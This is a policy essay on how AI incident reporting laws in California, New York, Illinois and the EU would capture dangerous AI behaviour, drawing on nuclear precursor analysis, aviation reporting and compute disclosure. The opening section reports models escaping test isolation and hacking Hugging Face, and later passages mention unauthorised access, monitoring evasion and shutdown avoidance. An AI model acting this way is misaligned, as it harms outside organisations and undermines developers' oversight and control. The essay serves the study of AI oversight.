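### The hacks of July 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the hack.

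None of these events triggered California's reporting duty. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI disclosed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The episode did not clearly fit any of the law's reporting categories. One covers theft of a model's weights, which is different from a model breaking into another company's computers. An escape can count as loss of control, but only if it causes death or injury, and nobody reported any. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among potentially catastrophic events, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest because it does not require injury, but a model can escape through a security flaw without deceiving its developer. The developer would also have to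 conclude that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The fact that the models had not been released was probably a smaller obstacle. The law requires the reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so incidents before release can qualify. But a model early in training may still be below the compute threshold.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted the rules to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to require stronger security throughout development. Monitoring matters because the 15-day reporting clock starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so the deadline doesn't apply to a breakout that nobody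 has noticed.

OpenAI's definition would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but apparently not a model escaping without touching anyone else's data, or a model sabotaging its developer's own safety research. Those events would bear at least as directly on whether people can keep control of AI.

Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The July hacks might well have qualified, although developers could still have disputed whether they had increased the risk.

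Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the opposite case. The libertarian think tank favours disclosure and incident reporting because they leave companies more room to experiment than technical requirements or approval before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers compulsory transparency a sensible first step for a technology that quickly makes detailed rules outdated. These are good arguments against strict controls on products, but they do not show that the reporting threshold should be high. California could require reports of many more events without limiting what companies may build. The main drawback would be the time that companies and officials spent on trivial cases.

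State officials acted quickly after the hacks. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), agencies had to make recommendations by mid-November on subjects including expanded incident reporting. The recommendations, which appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

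These proposals came less than four months after the hacks, but they are not yet law, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January. The evidence that prompted the proposals came from companies' voluntary disclosures, not from the reporting system the state set up for this purpose.

### What the first year showed

The public can read developers' risk plans and the reports they publish with new models, though companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from disclosure under California's public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal where developers and members of the public file incident reports.

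From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first official statistics will therefore arrive at least a year and a half after the California Report recommended incident reporting. Until then, outsiders have no right to learn how many reports developers have filed.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of the law's implementation published in November 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by giving lawmakers more evidence. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They conclude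 that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

Their judgement carries some weight because they support the approach and still find the reporting inadequate. But they are not detached observers, because the lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California Report, and another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group that produced it and has since joined Anthropic.

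Some of the gaps are in the statute itself. An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but does not have to. The law also gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the records behind a report.

Officials can't assume that companies already collect information about incidents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents. A company that doesn't investigate its own failures will have little to report, so it may look safer to outsiders than one that does.

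### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws share the same scope, definitions and core obligations. The EU requires incident reports under the AI Act and its code of practice. The table draws mainly on METR (2026), which compares all four sets of rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
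|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| What counts | Injury from weight theft or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Death, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
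| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| What the public gets | Risk plans, model reports and anonymised yearly incident statistics from 2027 | Risk plans and model reports | Risk plans, model reports and redacted audits | Summaries of risk plans and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |

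New York and Illinois ask for reports sooner than California does, but speed mainly helps officials contain an emergency. For experts who disagree about catastrophic risk, an account of what caused the incident is more useful, even if it takes months. The EU's code requires reports to include the chain of events and the root cause. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

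The EU's rules also cover many more kinds of harm. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it causes no injury or billion-dollar loss, so the July hacks fit the EU's rules better than California's. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. If the models that hacked Hugging Face were excluded, the EU's reporting duty would not have applied either. The Act also requires officials to keep companies' reports confidential, so outside researchers would not automatically see the root-cause reports.

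Illinois does the most to check whether companies follow their own procedures. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings. The auditor must determine whether the developer wrote and followed its risk plan, but does not have to assess whether its models are safe. An audit could reveal that a company never used its written system for spotting and handling incidents, which would help readers interpret a low number of incident reports.

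### What a count of incidents can tell outsiders

If the harm threshold for reporting is high, a year without reports is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous path, and expects developers to report a qualifying incident about once in 20 years if it is and about once in 1,000 years if it isn't. A year without reports should lower their estimate only to 19.2%. Ten such years should lower it to about 13%, but the models in question would be long obsolete by then.

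Suppose the reporting threshold is low enough to produce about 20 reports a year on the dangerous path and 10 on the safe one. If incidents occur independently, 10 reports in a year would lower the estimated probability of the dangerous path from 20% to about 1%, and 20 reports would raise it to about 92%. Lesser incidents can therefore be far more informative, but only to people who agree on how many to expect on each path. People on different sides of the AI debate don't agree on this, and linking minor incidents to the chance of a disaster requires methods that nuclear and aviation regulators spent decades developing.

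A lower threshold would also bring in more irrelevant reports. If every failure to follow an instruction counted, as it would under the proposed federal Risk Evaluation Act, reports of ordinary software errors would far outnumber the few that mattered. A practical rule might cover unauthorised access to outside systems, deliberate evasion of monitoring, and attempts to avoid shutdown, whether or not they caused harm. These are uncommon enough for officials to read each report, and all are relevant to the dispute about control.

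Raw counts can mislead as well. If a state received 12 reports one year and 24 the next, but AI agents did three times as much work in the second year, the rate of reported incidents would have fallen by a third. Better monitoring could also double the count without any change in the models' behaviour. SB 53 does not require developers to report how much people use their models, so its yearly statistics cannot be turned into a rate unless officials find usage figures elsewhere. Similarly, the Governor's office cites "dozens of recent incidents" in support of its proposals, but readers cannot tell from that figure whether dozens is many for the amount of testing that took place. The published results of Claude Mythos 5's hacking test include the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so readers can compare the rate with later tests.

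Anonymity also prevents readers from comparing developers. Gray Swan's results suggest that some models misbehave far more often than others, so the total number of incidents could depend heavily on one careless developer. California's statistics don't have to reveal this. If the total rose, readers could disagree about whether it reflected a general trend in AI or one company's poor controls, and the published figures might not show which explanation was right.

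Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a successful hack could help someone repeat it, and legislators wrote in SB 53 that releasing reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the law allows officials to share reports only with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and makes no provision for giving researchers access under confidentiality agreements. Letting a few experts, some sceptical of AI risk and some concerned about it, read the full reports would protect most of the secrets and show whether they still disagreed after seeing the same details.

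### Databases built from news reports

Public incident databases have almost the opposite strengths. Anyone can read them, they usually name the company involved, and they can include events below every legal threshold. A news-based database could have listed the Hugging Face hack as soon as the story broke, whereas California's first yearly report may not mention it.

*AI incident reporting*, a review of regulation in this area, points out that a voluntary public database of AI incidents need not meet any regulatory standard, and that developers do not have to contribute to it or resolve the problems it records. The database's editors usually cannot inspect a model's activity logs, so they may not know whether the model ignored an instruction or followed a bad one. News coverage also grows with public interest in AI, so a rise in entries may partly reflect increased coverage.

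Compulsory reports could correct much of this, because developers can see internal failures that no journalist would hear about. Comparing the reports with news coverage would also help officials find underreporting. If serious incidents appeared in the news but not in the state's files, either the definition was too narrow, as it was in July 2026, or a company had broken the law. The public could also help, since SB 53 lets anyone submit a report, though officials are only required to review those from developers.

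### Which reports would change minds

The sceptics in the forecasting studies wanted to see real cases of power-seeking or large-scale harm. They would probably learn most from a confirmed case, in ordinary use, of a model pursuing a goal nobody had given it and continuing after people tried to stop it. Dozens of escapes from test environments would be weaker evidence to them, because they could blame poor isolation and because the developers eventually regained control.

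People worried about AI risk already expect models to escape, so another escape would change their estimates less. Good news would be more informative to them, but only if it came from a system that would have detected problems. They might be reassured if developers monitored every internal model, outsiders audited the monitoring, and attempts to evade control became rarer as models became more capable. A lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services would not reassure them, because the July hacks produced no mandatory reports either.

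Both sides could learn from reports on how incidents ended. If developers usually caught a model within minutes and limited the damage, that would support the sceptics' view that people can deal with such problems as they arise. Those who worry that human control is fragile would have more support for their view if models often operated unnoticed for weeks. California's law does not require the reporting form to ask how long an incident lasted, who noticed it or what stopped it.

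## Nuclear and aviation incident reports as evidence about rare disasters

An incident report is evidence about catastrophe only if someone can work out how close the incident came to one. Nuclear engineers developed a way to do this in the late 1970s. No large commercial reactor in the United States had melted down, so people couldn't estimate the likelihood of a meltdown by counting past ones, and they disagreed about it.

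The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, sponsored by the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Its analysts had few nuclear records to draw on and took failure rates for pipes from places such as oil refineries. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis recommended applying the same analysis to real incidents at nuclear plants. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and much of the core melted. That June, work began on the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

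A precursor is an event that did little or no harm but completed part of the path to a disaster. In a July 1982 briefing, transcribed as NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), an NRC official explained to the agency's commissioners why precursors were useful. Nobody could wait for enough meltdowns to produce statistics, but plants had by then run for 400 to 500 reactor-years, and their smaller failures could be used to check whether predictions of the risk were roughly right.

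### From a reported fault to an accident rate

Plant operators must send the NRC a report when certain things go wrong, such as a safety system failing, even if nobody is hurt. Analysts then place each serious event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at every safety system that should respond. Each branch has a probability, one for the system succeeding and one for it failing. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end.

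The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of calculation. If an accident sequence began, for example because a plant lost offsite power, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If equipment was broken but was not needed while it was broken, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period.

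In one of the broken-equipment cases, workers at the Maine Yankee plant found during a test in February 1973 that ice had jammed the valve supplying water to one emergency pump and partly jammed the valve for another. No pipe had leaked, so the reactor did not need the pumps. The analysts had to estimate how likely a leak was while the valves were stuck, and how likely the rest of the plant was to cope with one. They recorded the fault as lasting 360 hours, presumably a standard assumption, since the ice storm had struck earlier on the day of the test.

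The following example uses invented numbers. Fifty reactors run for ten years, or 500 reactor-years, without any core damage. Their operators report 28 precursors:

| Invented event | Chance that each would have damaged the core | Number of events | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails while one of two emergency generators is out of order | 5% (second generator fails) × 10% (crew cannot restore power in time) = 0.5% | 2 | 0.01 |
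| A backup pump is broken for a tenth of a year | 2% (something calls on the pump) × 2% (the other pump fails) = 0.04% | 25 | 0.01 |
| All cooling water to the steam generators stops, and the crew restores it by hand | 8% (crew fails) | 1 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 28 | 0.10 |

Each event counts as a fraction of an accident. Together, the events add up to a tenth of an accident in 500 reactor-years, or one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. The absence of meltdowns alone would show much less. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, it would only make a rate above about one per 170 reactor-years unlikely.

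The 8% is the weakest part of the estimate. If another analyst trusts the crew more and enters 0.8%, the total falls to 0.028 and the rate to about one in 18,000. Both analysts accept that all 28 events happened, and disagree only about one judgement on one event.

### The first estimate and the industry's reply

The first full study had the same weakness. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of events between 1969 and 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, identified 169 as precursors and classed 52 of those as significant, meaning the chance of severe core damage was at least one in 1,000. Adding the 52 probabilities and dividing by 432 reactor-years gave an estimate of 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. A second calculation, which allowed for links between failures, gave 1.7.

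At those rates, a fleet of 70 reactors would have a case of severe core damage every three to eight years. The rates were 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, although that figure was for core melts, which are more extreme than severe damage.

The industry responded within months. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies had set up after Three Mile Island, reworked the important sequences and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue 1983), an NRC memo on the programme, lists the reasons. Two of them did little to show that the original figure was wrong. INPO counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowered the rate. It also assumed that repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents would work, so it was estimating future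 risk, whereas Minarick and Kukielka had estimated the risk over a past decade.

INPO's other, more substantial objections were that some of the events were irrelevant, that the event trees did not match the equipment in real plants, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. ACRS (1983), the minutes of a meeting of the NRC's outside safety advisers, shows how much the last objection mattered. Minarick and Kukielka had multiplied each failure by 0.1 if staff could easily fix it from the control room, by 0.5 if they could fix it at the equipment, and by 1 if they could not fix it in time. INPO changed some of the 1s to 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01. The event reports could not resolve this dispute about what crews would have done if more had gone wrong, because they described only what crews had done.

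The result also depended heavily on one accident, Three Mile Island, which contributed about half of the upper estimate. It counted as 1 because the core was actually damaged. An NRC staff member told the advisers that this biased the figure, and that the accident should have been assigned a probability, as the other events were. The study's preface raises a similar doubt about whether, in early 1979, an accident of that type was due every four years or every hundred.

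The preface also warns that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. INPO's figure, thirty times lower, was therefore within the study's stated uncertainty, and neither side could determine the disputed number precisely.

### What moved and what did not

| Basis of the estimate | One damaged core per |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 (core melt only) | 20,000 reactor-years |
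| Precursors of 1969–79, first version | 220 to 590 reactor-years |
| The same, divided by INPO's thirty | 6,700 to 17,600 reactor-years |
| The same precursors, revised by 1983 | 290 to 770 reactor-years |
| Average of published risk studies of individual plants, 1983 | 3,300 reactor-years |
| Precursors of 1980–81, preliminary | 4,000 reactor-years |

Peer review changed the original estimate only slightly, but new data for 1980–81 gave a rate about a tenth of the earlier one. The drop fits INPO's view that the repairs would help. However, the later period was short and had only eight events above one in 1,000, so Minogue read the figures "cautiously" as a downward trend. Minogue considered the precursor results compatible with the plant studies if the three worst events of the 1970s were left out, on the assumption that repairs had dealt with them. Leaving out those events removes most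 of the evidence that the plant studies were too optimistic.

The reports were more useful for correcting the early branches of the event trees. Small leaks of reactor coolant were about ten times as frequent as the Reactor Safety Study had assumed, and by July 1982 the NRC had raised the figure in its risk analyses, partly because of the event reports. Leaks can be counted directly, but estimates further along the tree are less reliable because they depend more on calculation and less on observation. For this reason, Minogue called the programme's best-known result, the rate of core damage, its least reliable one.

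Minogue valued the programme most for picking out the events that deserved attention. The peer reviewers criticised the probabilities, but the 52 events remained a defensible list of the most important among 19,400. People could agree to fix the problems these events revealed without agreeing on the chance of a meltdown, and several events had already led to changes in official practice. The second worst, after Three Mile Island, was a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which led to many safety improvements. Another, which began with a dropped light bulb at Rancho Seco in California, led to better power supplies for instruments.

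The programme continues, with a much lower threshold of one in a million for most events. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no statistically significant trend within the decade and takes this as a sign that safety management and oversight are working. But with so few events, a moderate rise could go undetected. Emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the programme's record, and even this was not a statistically significant trend. Two losses of outside power made up about 65% of the decade's estimated risk, so the total still depends on rare events.

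It is less clear whether the regulator and the industry now agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, published a blog post comparing the two sides' risk estimates for individual events (Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*). The industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the regulator's for the ten worst events in the 1982 study, and 12.7% for ten serious safety violations since 2000. Lochbaum concluded that decades of better data and models had barely narrowed the gap.

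But the first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides entered 100% because the accident had happened. Without it, the industry's figures for the other nine averaged about 2% of the regulator's. On that basis, the gap shrank over a generation from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold. The later cases may exaggerate the remaining gap. Lochbaum chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, so they probably include some whose risk it had overestimated. Plant owners also had a reason to argue for low figures, because the rating affects how closely the NRC supervises them.

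### What the reports missed at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers inspecting the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found cracked, leaking nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten through the thick steel around one of them, leaving only about 16.5 square inches of stainless-steel lining there to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

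The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage at 0.6% for the year before the discovery. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years. The precursor programme could not have counted it during that time, because operators can report only what they have found.

There had been signs. Staff had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years without needing to clean them. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, admitted that people had noticed each problem but not what the problems meant together. In 2000 the NRC's inspector at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the lid, which are pictured in the GAO report. The NRC later let the plant postpone the shutdown during which workers would have inspected the nozzles.

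The inspection and the repairs that followed uncovered two more faults. Loose coatings and debris could have blocked the drain that would supply the emergency pumps with water after a leak, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Some of these defects dated from the plant's construction. By the NRC's best estimates, each fault alone added only a few chances in a million to the risk. They were far more dangerous in combination with the weakened lid, because the plant would have depended on that drain and those pumps if the lid had burst. Scoring each report separately can therefore miss most of the danger, and the precursor programme now looks for faults that overlap in time.

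The 0.6% was partly a matter of opinion, because the analysts had to ask experts how fast the hole might have grown. The estimate also ranged from about half a per cent to several per cent, depending on the assumptions about the drain. The final analysis appeared almost three years after the discovery.

Davis-Besse had also produced an early warning of Three Mile Island. In a 1977 incident there, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew would do 18 months later. The 1982 study still gave the incident a low probability of core damage. One of its authors told the ACRS meeting that the plant's legally required report had not contained enough information about the cutback.

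### Aviation's confidential reports

Pilots and air traffic controllers have a different system, which grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

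The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA also agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and have no other violation in the previous five years. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

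The aviation reporting system has collected more than two million reports and now receives around 100,000 a year. US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The aviation reports describe confusing charts, misheard instructions, fatigue and other problems that may break no rule and leave no trace in official records. The people who file them also explain what they were thinking, which helps investigators understand why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time. A few reports about a misleading chart can justify redrawing it, regardless of how often pilots misread it.

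The reports are poor evidence of how often incidents happen. Suppose 400 pilots report misunderstanding a certain instruction. There were 800 cases if half of the pilots who misunderstood it filed a report, and 20,000 if one in fifty did. The FAA knows how many flights took off but rarely how many received that instruction, so even the true number of cases would not give a rate. Immunity also skews which mistakes get reported, because people have most reason to report those that the FAA might otherwise punish. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that an airline has encouraged its pilots to file reports, or that more pilots fear being caught.

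### What the precursor method would need for AI

To estimate the rate of a disaster from smaller events, analysts need an agreed model of how accidents unfold, reports that operators cannot withhold, and a measure of exposure such as reactor-years. For AI, mandatory reporting is only partial, little exposure data is public, and an agreed accident model is the hardest of the three to supply.

Reactor engineers disagreed by a factor of thirty even though they knew which pumps and valves would have to fail before a fault damaged the core. People who disagree about AI have not agreed on the steps to a catastrophe, let alone their probabilities. In another invented example, suppose an AI agent breaks into an outside network, and a catastrophe would require three more steps: the agent keeps its access after someone notices, people fail to shut it down, and the damage spreads across society. A concerned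 analyst who gives each step a 10% chance would count the break-in as a thousandth of a catastrophe, while a sceptic who gives each step 1% would count it as a millionth. After ten more break-ins, their estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand.

Writing out the steps would still be useful, because reports of how incidents ended could test the early ones. If shutdown attempts worked 98 times out of 100, the concerned analyst would have to lower the 10% estimate or explain why the hundred cases were too easy. The last step would remain a matter of judgement, as the end of the event tree does for reactors. The nuclear record also suggests that parties who cannot agree on the total risk may still agree on which incidents deserve a repair.

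Nuclear operators must report failed safety equipment even when nothing else goes wrong, whereas California's AI law did not cover the breakouts of July 2026, which were precursors in the nuclear sense. Nuclear inspectors also find problems that operators have not reported. One of the ten US precursors in 2024, a failed generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, was identified through an inspection rather than an event report. AI regulators have no comparable staff inside the companies.

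A confidential reporting channel like aviation's would be easier to set up than an inspectorate. Engineers at rival AI companies could report odd AI behaviour to a body with no power to punish them, and that body could warn the other companies. The reports might reveal steps towards a disaster that nobody had thought to include in the risk model, but they could not show how common those steps are.

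Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for most hazards, because companies that run models on their own servers can log what the models do. Choosing a unit is difficult, however. A reactor-year in 1975 was much like one in 1978, but an hour in which a model answers homework questions is very different from an hour in which it runs code with internet access. Regulators could begin by asking developers how many hours each model spends running code or using outside networks, with testing and ordinary use counted separately, because those are the hours in which a breakout is possible.

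## Disclosure of computing power and training progress

Regulators need to know which developers are building models that warrant questions, and most AI laws use training compute to identify them. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they can report a run before there is a model to test. Because these runs are expensive, a high compute threshold exempts universities and small companies from reporting.

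### How to estimate training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights. To predict one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all:

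training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and is about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order. In 2024, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar size.

An auditor can check the total computing power a developer reports for a training run against the hardware it used. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them 40% busy. Together they would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ over 65 days. If the developer reported a much smaller total for a run of that length, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

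The formula covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, so developers have to count that separately.

### What the US government collected

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers also had to report how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of safety tests on topics such as biological weapons and self-replication.

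Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of the chips in the example. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the rule would alert officials to anyone able to do so.

The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun requiring these reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies that had crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to report every quarter and answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

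The rule never took effect. The Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The party made this promise before the department proposed the rule, so it was not responding to what the reports contained.

The department did not publish the companies' answers, and few officials saw them. Outside estimates suggest that no model's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations until Grok 3, which xAI released a month after the repeal, so the department may have learned more about companies' plans than about finished models. People who disagreed about AI risk learned little beyond roughly how many companies were near the frontier. The order's main legacy is its threshold, which California's SB 53 and the proposed federal Risk Evaluation Act both use.

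### The EU's notification duty

Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission asks them to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins. They may use the parameter formula or the hardware method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

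A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of, for example, its abilities or number of users. The US order had no comparable way to cover models below its thresholds.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this class, subject to protection for trade secrets. The list is meant only to identify the models. The amount of compute used to train each one belongs in technical documentation, which developers must give the AI Office on request but do not have to publish. An outsider therefore could not use the list to distinguish a model that barely passed 10²⁵ from one that used a hundred times as much, or to work out how fast training runs are growing.

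### The case against fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with the same compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ less than four years from now. But the largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the US threshold, and the gains may be different at full scale.

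Some efficient models are already well below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet US officials considered DeepSeek's models important enough to test.

Developers can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run, for example by having it do more computation before it answers, an approach known as "reasoning". Measures of training compute don't include this extra computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws on frontier AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning.

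Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold is used to choose which developers to question, and that crossing it doesn't mean a model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want officials to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the number. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor proxy for harm, which is a serious problem for a rule that restricts models. They defend it as a trigger for closer scrutiny until governments can evaluate the risks themselves.

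This reply is persuasive for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers lose only the time it takes to file a report. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because officials learn nothing about them. The EU's power to add smaller models helps only if somebody notices those models.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A measure of what a model has learned would reflect gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published one such measure, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

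Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average over every token in the test text. An average of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%.

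OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a model gives the correct token a 50% probability, a year of progress at the old pace would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new pace would raise it to 58%.

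The loss record that OpenAI shared resolved a dispute about whether pretraining had stopped improving almost at once. In January 2025, Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining was "hitting a wall", but outsiders could not check this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. People who saw a plateau were therefore largely right about OpenAI at the time, but wrong if they expected it to last. If OpenAI had been required to report loss, outsiders could have seen both the plateau and its end as they happened.

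### What the loss figures leave out

Pretraining loss does not measure capability gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning.

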